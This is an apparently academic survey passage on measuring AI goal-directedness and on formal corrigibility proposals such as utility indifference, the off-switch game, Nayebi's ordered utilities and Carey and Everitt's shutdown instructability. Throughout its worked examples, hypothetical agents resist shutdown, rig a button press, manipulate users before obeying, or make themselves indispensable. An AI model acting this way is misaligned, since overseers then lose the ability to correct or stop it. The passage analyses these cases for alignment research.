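In one test case, a switch determines whether the mouse wins by moving towards the cheese or away from it, and the mouse knows the switch's position and moves accordingly. The algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller classifies the switch as a mechanism, because the mouse's response then counts as a change of policy. If the modeller classifies the switch as an ordinary variable, the mouse is responding to one more thing it observes, just as it responds to the cheese.

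Kenton and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because in their account a mechanism stays fixed over many trials. A switch that flips before every trial, in full view of the mouse, is therefore an ordinary variable, while one that stays in the same position for months is a mechanism. The modeller still has to judge which of the two a switch is if it flips every few days.

MEG needs no such labels, but it has the opposite weakness, because it scores behaviour only in the situations that the policy reaches. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores. Suppose that a mouse can enter either of two rooms, each with twenty left-or-right choices worth a point if correct. Two mice have policies that differ only in which room they enter. Both would choose perfectly in the first room and at random in the second. The mouse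 that enters the first room has a MEG of 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, and the mouse that enters the second has a MEG of zero.

The switch has the same effect. While it stays in the normal position, a mouse that obeys it and a mouse that ignores it make identical moves, and both have a MEG of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying MEG under changed conditions might fix the problem, and they leave this to future work. For the mouse, the calculation is short. If the switch is reversed in a known share *r* of trials, the mouse that obeys it keeps its score of 0.69, and the mouse that ignores it has a score of

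ln 2 + *r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

This is 0.37 when *r* is one in ten and zero when *r* is one half. Above one half it rises again, because the mouse now reliably loses. MEG can therefore detect adaptation if the modeller includes the changes, but the size of the effect depends on how often they happen. The modeller decides how common each condition is in this version of MEG, just as they decide which variables are mechanisms in the adaptation test.

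### What behaviour cannot reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in new conditions. The observer knows the agent's goal, and knows that the agent always takes the action it considers best and correctly predicts the effect of every action in the original environment. The observer also sees the results of every action there, but doesn't know the agent's *world model*, its picture of how causes produce effects.

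Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Two-fifths of patients have good blood pressure. Every patient is then put on a second drug that makes blood pressure good. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen, but they recommend different treatments:

| Patients who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before the drug, good blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
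| Seen before the drug, poor blood pressure | 33% | 33% |
| With the drug, according to one world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

Both models are possible because nobody has seen what happens when the drug corrects poor blood pressure. Something unobserved, such as a patient's general fitness, might affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. Of all patients, 40% already had good blood pressure, and half of those recover with treatment A. So between 20% and 80% of all patients might recover with A once everyone takes the drug. The range for treatment B is 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

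In this simple setting, Bellot and colleagues' first theorem implies that an observer can rule out a treatment if and only if its highest possible recovery rate is below another treatment's lowest. If 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure and the recovery rates in each group had stayed the same, counting only these patients as known would put the recovery rate between 45% and 55% for A and at 90% or more for B, so the system would have to choose B. The prediction improves as the new condition becomes more common in the old data.

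Watching the agent in more environments also narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not what, the observer can never rule out any decision. The same holds if there is no limit on how the agent's real goal may differ from the observed one. The observer can learn something if the two goals are linked, for example if the system judges at least 90% of recovered patients to be healthy by its own standard.

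These results limit what we can conclude from a high MEG. A goal may perfectly predict a system's behaviour in one environment without determining its next action in another. The adaptation test partly avoids this limit because the experimenter changes the conditions and observes the result, but this works only for changes that someone can safely try.

### Whether the measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On Dennett's intentional stance, several descriptions of a system in terms of goals may work equally well in different contexts, so a measurement does not reveal a property the system has by itself.

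They add a practical argument about two mice that are after the same cheese, each taking the other's choice into account. What one mouse should do depends on the other's strategy, so the simple causal diagram no longer works, and the game theory calculations that could replace it grow exponentially with the number of choices. This is a serious obstacle to measurement, but a quantity too hard to compute may still have a definite value. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

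Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system is no easier, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about goals, since the networks only sorted points into two groups, and they concede that the classifiers may have been at fault. A more telling example is a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If the yellow thing it finds is always cheese, part of what makes cheese its goal is outside its head.

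To support their claim that agency is relative to a frame of reference, Abel and colleagues take each condition for agency in turn. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions in pursuit of the goal. Someone has to make a choice before judging any of these:

- *Boundary.* A person feeling the way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
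- *Source of action.* The verdict in *Discovering Agents* depends on which variables the causal model contains.
- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees.
- *Adjustment.* A policy that gives a different response to each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices together a *reference frame*. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted the point about variables. They describe a learning system in which one part, the critic, predicts rewards and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents and a less detailed one contains only one, and they regard both diagrams as accurate.

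The examples show that a verdict can depend on a prior choice of frame, but they don't support Abel and colleagues' claim that this choice is arbitrary. Describing the broken thermostat as having a goal adds no predictions to those we can already make from "it always sets 20 degrees". Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames.

A measurement that depends on a frame can still be exact. A train's speed depends on what it is measured against, but people who agree on that will get the same number. Likewise, anyone who takes the smell as the weak-nosed mouse's input will calculate a MEG of 0.69, and anyone who takes the cheese's position as its input will calculate 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

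Speeds can also be converted from one frame to another by a rule. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work. For the weak-nosed mouse, however, anyone who knows how reliable the nose is can convert one score into the other. The two scores differ by 0.50, which is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), the standard measure of uncertainty for a nose that is wrong one time in five.

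Some verdicts do not depend on the choice of inputs. For a stated goal, MEG is zero exactly when a policy does as well on average as random moves. Adding or removing an input changes neither average, so no choice of inputs can make the random mouse goal-directed towards the cheese or reduce the weak-nosed mouse's score to zero.

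## Formal definitions of corrigibility

An agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more while it is running. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then do less to achieve its current one. Some definitions of corrigibility are meant to remove these reasons, and others require the agent to accept correction in spite of them.

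Soares and colleagues set four informal criteria for a corrigible agent. It must accept changes and shutdown, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, fix broken safety measures or at least report that they are broken, and stay correctable as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

To make the problem small enough to treat mathematically, Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its utility function. The function must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build other agents only if they obey the button too, and it should pursue its normal task unless someone presses the button. These conditions are narrower than the criteria because they leave out repair and cover deception only where it affects the button. An agent that lied to its programmers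 about everything else could meet all five.

### Removing the stake in shutdown

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a guard ready to blow it up if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator or the guard, but it would lose that reason if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as carrying on. Armstrong's method makes the two values equal by adjusting the AI's utility function to compensate for any utility it would lose in the explosion.

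Soares and colleagues applied the method to the shutdown button. Their agent takes an action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Let W be the utility of its normal work and S the utility of shutting down. The agent receives W if nobody presses the button and S + f(*a*) if someone does, where

f(*a*) = E[W | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*].

In the earlier example of an agent that deceived its programmers, work was worth 10 to an honest agent and 9 to a deceptive one, and shutting down was worth 2. With compensation, an honest agent gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 + 8 = 10 if someone does. A deceptive agent gets 9 either way, so honesty is better and the chance of a press no longer matters. Because f depends only on the first action, an agent that sees a press can do nothing better than shut down.

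Soares and colleagues proved that, until it sees a press, this agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button, so it prepares badly for a press. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the button would lower the value of its work from 10 to 9.9. If the machines kept running after a shutdown, S would fall by 1,000. But the compensation makes up the whole loss, so the agent gets 9.9 if it makes the machines obey the button and 10 if it doesn't. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* also requires the AI to want to preserve its switch, and this formula does not give it that preference.

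The agent can even gain by arranging a press. Suppose a coin toss decides whether its work is worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). If the agent waits, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value of the work given no press is then 10, and the compensation gives the agent the same value after a press, so it builds the arm. Armstrong had advised triggering the explosion with something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability could not change. But when people press a button in response to what they see, the probability of a press can change.

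*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the conditional probabilities with interventions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write it as choosing the plan with the highest value of

E[W | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

The agent plans for both cases as though its actions could not affect which one occurs. Intervening on the button gives no information about the coin, so the arm no longer raises the expected value of work, which stays at 5. For the construction machines, the safe plan scores 9.9 + 2 = 11.9 and the careless plan scores 10 − 998 = −988. The agent therefore makes the machines safe, and for the same reason it would repair a shutdown mechanism it expected to need.

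Neither kind of indifference stops an agent from manipulating people for other reasons. In an example by Carey and Everitt, a person wants the AI to shut down half the time. Unless the AI manipulates them, they request shutdown at exactly those times. Manipulation earns the AI some extra reward for its task, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey the resulting request. This gives the person an average utility of −¼, compared with 0 if the AI always shut down. An agent that is indifferent to what people ask for also has no reason to keep them well informed.

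*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) extends the idea from shutdown to any change that people make to an agent's goal. The agent predicts the reward that each action would bring if it could block all updates without losing reward, and this prediction also determines its reward when it accepts an update. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10, and the agent could give up 1 to block an update that might cancel the delivery. Delivering without blocking scores 10 and blocking the update first scores 9, however likely the update is. The agent pursues this score *myopically*, without regard to its later scores. A recursive version extends corrigibility to any agents that the first agent creates. In the 2026 version of the paper, goals transformed this way produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, when researchers put them in the prompt, in language models.

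### Interruptions during learning

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 6 or carry boxes in the yard for a reward of 10. Half the time it rains, and someone brings the robot inside before it has earned anything. If the robot learns from its average results, it will value the yard at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and learn to stay indoors, avoiding the place where people interrupt it.

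A *safely interruptible* agent learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it. *Q-learning*, a standard method, has this property because it values a state by the best action available there. It would value the yard at 10, so the robot would go out. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, including actions people forced on the robot, so it learns the bias unless someone modifies the method.

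This definition covers only how interruptions affect learning. It doesn't require the robot to obey, because the person carrying it overrides whatever it chose. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds that neither this method nor utility indifference ensures that an agent is honest or that its successors are corrigible.

### Deference from uncertainty

Under indifference, an agent obeys people whether or not it thinks they are right. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They modeled a robot that wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can take the action it is considering, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

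Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot defers because the human knows whether the action is good and it doesn't.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

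0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4.

| Chance of human error | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Uncertain agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defers | Obeys |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Defers | Obeys |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Could do either | Obeys |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | Acts | Obeys |

The indifferent agent's compliance does not depend on *e*, because once someone has pressed the button, the agent gains extra value only by shutting down. In the last row, shutting down leaves the human worse off by 2 on average.

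If the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, the uncertain agent defers to anyone whose error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*, the probability that the action is bad. As the agent learns what people want, it becomes more certain and defers less. An agent that is 99% sure the action is good will overrule anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

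Thorstad thinks that uncertainty could nevertheless make many agents stop when it matters most, because a request to shut down is evidence of danger. He compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but prefers to drop it once its owner asks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but accepts that override can be an advantage when the agent is uncertain about that goal.

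*Core Safety Values* describes Garber and colleagues' (2025) version of the game, in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. In this version, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less, because the human also learns something from the robot's choice to defer.

### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

The calculation above assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. Suppose instead that the action is good with probability 0.6, but the agent believes the probability is 0.99, and the human is wrong one time in twenty. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring. Pressing the button would not change the agent's decision. After a press, the probability that the action is harmful is 0.93, but the agent would calculate it as 0.16 because its prior is wrong.

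*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) calculates how much harm an error in an AI's reward function can do. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI works for a human whose reward function it has to infer. In Carey's example, a safe option is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. One time in ten, the AI's reward function has a sign error that makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. A faulty AI then takes the risky option and ignores any instruction to shut down. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide one time in twenty, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other cases cannot make up for this loss, and the expected payoff is negative.

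If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the button, the human can order the safe option and shut the AI down if it disobeys. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation where the button works if it can. Carey also tried a simple version of utility indifference, which compensates the AI for a shutdown once it has reached the button. The AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button lowers its utility at all, and avoids the button if doing so raises its utility even slightly, for example by letting it reuse the button's parts.

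Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems as a wrong reward function. The theorems about the off-switch game do not cover these cases, because they assume the AI's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. This is a strong assumption, because people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in an AI that has no incentive to remove it.

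Uncertainty does not rule out manipulation either. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants one of three things and says which. After manipulation, one kind of person instead names the next thing on the list, while another kind still answers accurately. An AI that thinks it knows which kind of person it has manipulates them and corrects for any distortion in the answer. It expects a higher payoff than the average of ⅔ it would get from honest obedience with either kind, but it averages −⅔ if it has misjudged the person.

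### Nayebi's ordered utilities

In *Core Safety Values*, Aran Nayebi gives the agent five utilities, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval instead of acting alone;
2. leaving people's access to the off-switch unchanged;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities. Suppose the task utility ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, while another utility, with a weight of 100, is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval. Acting without approval then lowers the sum by 200 compared with waiting, and the task can make up at most 20 of that. Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps between all the weights, every optimal policy in a single round of the off-switch game waits for the human, leaves the switch alone and never lies.

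The proof holds however unreliable the human is, so in the worked case this agent defers at every value of *e*. At *e* = 0.7, deferring is worth 6 − 7 = −1, so the human would be better off if the agent had shut down at once, even though it is corrigible. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, and vice versa. In a single round, this agent does people no harm on average as long as shutdown is harmless and they switch the agent off whenever they should expect it to do harm.

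For longer tasks, Nayebi adds a "control meter" that tracks how much control people have lost. A corrigible agent may not take an action that raises the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing, and any agents it creates must meet the same conditions. Another theorem bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if its learned utilities and its planning are imperfect.

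This theorem covers only very short-sighted agents, for a reason that takes a few lines of algebra. Let γ be the *discount factor*, the weight on a reward one step later compared with a reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than

2Rγ/(1 − γ),

where R is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than that utility's own weight, *w*. But R is more than 4*w*, since the other three safety utilities weigh more. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be less than 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1/81 of an immediate one. An agent that discounts so steeply would have little reason to start a long project, or to resist shutdown in order to finish one.

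Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalties for deception, arguing that an agent that still has a reason to mislead people will search for ways the penalty doesn't cover. Nayebi's third utility leaves such a gap because it depends only on whether each statement is true. If the fifth utility is badly specified, the agent could gain by misleading people with true statements.

Nayebi proves that no program can tell, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the definition. Such a program could also tell whether any given computation ever finishes, which no program can do. But it is feasible to check for violations over a fixed and reasonably short number of steps.

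### People's influence over the agent

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, measures how far people can change an agent's policy. The measure adapts empowerment, which does the same for an agent's influence over its own future. It is

max I(human's policy now; agent's policy later),

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other, and the maximum covers every probability distribution over the policies that the human could think of and follow.

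If the human can install any of eight policies in the agent, the score is 3 bits. The score is zero if the agent disables the terminal people use to reprogram it, or if it manipulates people into installing the same policy whatever they wanted. Copying someone's movements doesn't raise the score, because an agent that always copies has a fixed policy.

The score doesn't measure what people want or what they lose through a correction. As Turner points out, an agent could kill the human just before making the change the human asked for and still score highly. A commenter on the post imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the bad policies would score about 166 bits, compared with only about 100 for a free choice among the good ones. Turner offers the measure to quantify one aspect of corrigibility and warns that a capable AI should not maximise it.

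Harms (2024), in *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, doubts that anyone will soon find exactly the right formula for corrigibility, and thinks it more important to find a simple and natural concept that people can point an AI towards. The essay is part of a series proposing corrigibility as an AI's only goal. Under the conditions set by Soares and colleagues, corrigibility competes with the agent's normal task, so someone has to decide how much of the task to give up. An agent whose only goal was corrigibility would do tasks only because people asked it to, but any mistake in its concept of corrigibility would affect everything it did.

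*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) calls a self-modifying agent *teachable* if, after any permitted series of modifications, it can still use people's corrections to change its beliefs and later decisions. An agent that has lost this ability is *structurally incorrigible*, even if it does not intend to resist anyone. One proposed safeguard is to reserve some of the agent's learning capacity for future corrections.

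This differs in substance from the definitions based on a button. An agent could shut down at every request and still repeat the same mistake after every restart, because the correction changed nothing or fixed only that one case. It would meet all five conditions for the shutdown button but would not be teachable. Another agent could learn readily from criticism but refuse to shut down.

### Coverage of the four criteria

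| Proposal | Correction | Honesty | Repair | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Shutdown only | No | No | No |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown only | No | If shutdown requires it | Yes |
| Safe interruptibility | Prevents learned resistance | No | No | No |
| Deference from uncertainty | While the human's judgement seems worth having | Only with a correct model of the human | Only while the switch seems useful | Only while their deference seems useful |
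| Nayebi's utilities | Yes | Rules out lies | No | Yes, if they inherit the utilities |
| Turner's measure | Counts possible changes | Only if manipulation limits those changes | Only if repair allows more changes | No |
| Teachability | Learning only | No | No | Self-modification only |

Nayebi's second utility penalises any change, up or down, in the probability that the off-switch works. Surprisingly, it therefore penalises mending a broken switch as much as breaking a working one, even when a human has approved the repair. The agent can still report the fault, which meets the repair criterion's minimum requirement. Removing the penalty for improvements would fix the problem, although the fourth utility might need the same change.

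Soares and colleagues asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on making sure that people can still shut it down, and every proposal that involves a button leaves this question open. An agent that spends as much as possible might use up valuable resources checking the button over and over, while one that spends none is the careless agent with the construction machines.

They also pointed out that shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once. If it first dismantled what it had built, parts of it would have to keep running for hours or days. Carey and Everitt, who define a behavioural version of corrigibility called shutdown instructability, suggest that a system running an electricity network should shut down by ceasing to influence the world and responsibly handing control back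 to its user. Unless the definition specifies how long the handover may take, two people could apply it to this system and disagree about whether the system had obeyed.

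## Which definitions of corrigibility imply which

Utility indifference, causal indifference and deference from uncertainty are methods for building a corrigible agent. Comparing what they achieve requires definitions that apply to any agent, however it was built. Carey and Everitt state several such definitions in one causal model, prove how they are related, and work out what each method must assume to produce an agent that satisfies them.

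Their model of the shutdown problem is a chain of five events:

1. The AI makes a decision that may influence a human.
2. The human either requests shutdown or doesn't.
3. The AI decides how to respond.
4. The AI, along with any agents it has created, either shuts down or keeps running.
5. The human ends up with some utility, where 0 is neutral.

Events 3 and 4 are separate because an agent may try to stop but fail, for instance if it has built helpers that ignore the request.

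### Five chatbots

The main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. A user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike the conversation. Continuing is worth +1 to a user who enjoys it and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0. Users normally request shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite of what they want.

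An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience.* P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The agent shuts down whenever someone requests it, including at times when the human would not normally have done so.
- *Vigilance.* The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever they should expect, given what they can observe, to do worse under the agent's policy than if it shut down. Requesting shutdown more often than that is allowed.
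- *Caution.* If the agent shut down, the human's average utility would be at least 0.

A *weakly* instructable agent meets the same conditions, except that it only has to obey requests that actually occur. Suppose a chatbot can tell how users feel, never manipulates them, and acts on their feelings instead of their words. It shuts down whenever a user actually asks it to, because only users who dislike the conversation ask. But it would ignore a request from a user who was enjoying the conversation, so it is only weakly instructable.

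An agent is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever the human should expect to be better off if it did, whether or not they ask it to. It is *non-obstructive* for a set of changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after any of those changes, the human would do at least as well on average as if the agent had shut down.

Carey and Everitt discuss the first two policies in the next table, and the other results follow from the same definitions. All five chatbots are cautious because shutting down is always worth 0. The last column covers only changes that leave the user vigilant.

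| Chatbot's policy | Average utility | Obedient | User vigilant | Instructable | Aligned | Non-obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the user and obeys | ½ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates, then does the opposite of what the user asks | ½ | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulates and obeys | −½ | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Respects the user but does the opposite | −½ | No | Yes | No | No | No |
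| Always shuts down | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two chatbots produce the same outcomes. Both keep talking to users who enjoy it and shut down for the rest, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The second chatbot does this by making users say the wrong thing and then correcting for it.

These manipulated users count as vigilant because Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance depends on what the agent will actually do. A manipulated user who dislikes the conversation asks the chatbot to continue, but it shuts down anyway, so the user loses nothing by failing to request shutdown. The second chatbot fails to be instructable only because it is disobedient. Carey and Everitt also write that the respectful chatbot preserves vigilance by not manipulating, which suggests that manipulation would destroy vigilance, but under their definition it does not in this case.

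### The proved relations

| If an agent is | Must it also be | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructable | Aligned | Yes |
| Instructable | Beneficial (average utility of at least 0) | Yes |
| Aligned and cautious | Beneficial | Yes |
| Beneficial | Aligned | No |
| Aligned | Weakly instructable | Under four conditions |
| Obedient, with a vigilant human | Non-obstructive | Yes, for changes that preserve vigilance |
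| Non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance | Obedient, with a vigilant human | Yes |
| Non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance | Instructable | No |
| Aligned | Non-obstructive for those changes | No |

Instructability implies alignment because a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it would be better, and an obedient agent then complies. The human therefore never expects to do worse than if the agent had shut down. Averaging over everything the human might observe gives

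E[U] ≥ E[U | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0.

Alignment alone implies the first inequality, and the second inequality is caution itself. The converse fails because an agent can be beneficial on average but harmful in particular cases. For example, a chatbot that never manipulates anyone and never shuts down averages 0, which counts as beneficial, but it keeps talking to users who dislike it.

Caution rules out some harmful agents that non-obstruction allows. Suppose an agent reorganises a hospital so that nobody else can run it. Keeping the agent now leaves people 10 below neutral, and shutting it down would leave them 100 below. The staff have no reason to request shutdown, so they count as vigilant, and the agent would obey if they requested it. The agent is therefore non-obstructive for changes that preserve vigilance, even though it has done harm and made itself indispensable.

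Going from alignment to weak instructability takes four conditions:

- The agent does not always shut down.
- Its response to the human settles whether it shuts down.
- If the human requests shutdown or is not vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is the better option.
- The agent is cautious.

If an agent receives a request to shut down and can't rule out that the human is right, it must comply to be sure of shutting down when it needs to. This doesn't apply to the chatbot that manipulates users and does the opposite of what they ask, because it violates the third condition by being certain that a user who asks it to stop is enjoying the conversation.

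As printed, however, the third condition is much stronger. It requires that, if the human ever requests shutdown, they might do worse under the agent's actual policy than if it shut down. The human never does worse in this sense under an aligned agent, because the agent would shut down whenever continuing would be worse for them, and the two outcomes would then be equal. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only aligned agents whose humans never request shutdown. The informal argument does work if we compare shutting down with continuing, rather than with the agent's actual policy, and apply the condition separately to each possible observation.

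### The equivalence with non-obstruction

Alexander Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason to want corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt partly confirmed this by proving that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

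The proof in one direction is short. Obedience concerns what the agent does after a request, so it still holds after any change in what the human wants or when they ask. Vigilance is assumed to hold after these changes too. The human therefore still does at least as well as they would under shutdown.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt start from an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a human whom it would harm. If the agent would ignore a request in some situation, they imagine a human who makes that request and strongly dislikes being disobeyed. If the human sometimes fails to request shutdown when they should, Carey and Everitt suppose that continuing to run in those cases is disastrous. A large enough penalty lowers the human's average utility below what shutdown would give.

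The chatbot that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what the user asks is aligned, but it fails this test. Suppose the user comes to care only about obedience, with being obeyed worth +1 and being disobeyed worth −1. This chatbot always disobeys, so the average value is −1. If it always shut down, it would obey by chance half the time, and the average would be 0.

A less unusual change has the same effect. If users stop falling for the manipulation and make honest requests, the chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask. It now stops for users who enjoy the conversation and keeps talking to those who don't, so it averages −½, while the respectful chatbot would still average ½.

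The theorem depends heavily on its restriction to changes that preserve vigilance. Suppose users who once enjoyed talking to the respectful chatbot now find it a waste of time, but carry on out of habit. Half of all users then lose 1, and the average is −½, which is worse than shutdown. The restriction excludes this case because these users should request shutdown but don't.

Without any restriction, only an agent that always shuts down would be non-obstructive, because for any agent that sometimes keeps running, one can imagine a human who hates this but never says so. Some restriction is therefore necessary, but this one excludes people who fail to notice that an agent no longer serves them, which is a likely way for things to go wrong. Whom it excludes also depends on the agent being tested. The users who chat out of habit are excluded when testing the respectful chatbot, but they count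 when testing the one that always shuts down, since they lose nothing by not asking it to shut down.

The other half of the theorem is more informative. It shows that a single disobedient response, even in a situation that never arises, makes an agent obstructive to someone. But this result depends on allowing the human to have any possible values. An autopilot that refused to switch off in mid-air would count as obstructive, because someone could care more about being obeyed than about surviving. If only values that people are likely to hold were allowed, some disobedient agents might not count as obstructive.

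### What the methods have to assume

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly instructable agent if several things are true:

- An agent that does its normal task as well as it can, as though nobody would request shutdown, leaves the human vigilant.
- It also leaves itself able to shut down.
- Whatever it does, the human might or might not request shutdown.
- Whatever it has done, shutting down is harmless on average.

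Causal indifference requires weaker assumptions. The agent plans for a request as an intervention, so some obedient policy must exist, but not every attractive first move has to leave shutdown possible. Causal indifference also produces full rather than weak instructability. But it still requires that the policies that are best by the causal indifference criterion are cautious and leave the human vigilant.

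Carey and Everitt call this link between indifference and vigilance a "bridging assumption", and the result depends mostly on it. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people informed, so something else must make the human vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's example, indifferent agents manipulate a person and then obey. The person may want shutdown but fail to ask for it, with a loss of 4 each time. The agents are obedient but do not ensure vigilance, so neither is instructable.

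Value learning, in which the AI tries to work out what the human wants and provide it, leads more naturally to alignment. Carey and Everitt prove that a value learner is aligned if it controls whether it shuts down, the human never requests shutdown needlessly, and, by the time it responds, the AI knows the human's values and everything the human has observed.

But a value learner has no particular reason to be obedient. In the chatbot example, the respectful chatbot and the one that manipulates and does the opposite both average ½, the highest any policy can achieve. A value learner that can predict the effects of manipulation could choose either.

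The choice matters when the AI is wrong about people. In the earlier example, where a person wants one of three things, the AI manipulated the person and did badly if it had misjudged how they would react. Carey and Everitt treat a switch from the person the AI expects to one who reacts differently as preserving vigilance. The AI's policy is therefore aligned for the first person and obstructive for the second, even though both want the same things.

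Carey and Everitt also propose a method that maximises any chosen reward, but only among policies that are obedient, cautious and ensure vigilance. If such a policy exists, the method produces an instructable agent by construction. However, vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. Anyone who could write that function down could build an AI to maximise it, and would not need corrigibility, which is meant to protect people when they get the function wrong.

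They suggest approximations that do not require knowing the function. AI advisers could debate a plan, interpretability tools could help detect lies, and penalties for large or irreversible side effects could encourage caution. The definition requires vigilance with certainty, which none of these would ensure. It is an open question how close an approximation has to be for the guarantees to roughly hold.

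### Behaviour without intent

All of these definitions concern an agent's actions and their results, but Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. A chatbot that tries to manipulate its users but is too clumsy to change what they say can be instructable, and testing it would not reveal that a more persuasive version might not be.

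Instructability also depends on the human. Even the respectful chatbot isn't instructable if users are too distracted to ask it to stop when they dislike the conversation. An AI that is willing to stop but acts too quickly for anyone to react isn't instructable either. Carey and Everitt accept this, and describe instructability as a joint property of an agent and a particular human. They also acknowledge that an agent might manipulate people into being vigilant if it did enough good to make up for the manipulation.

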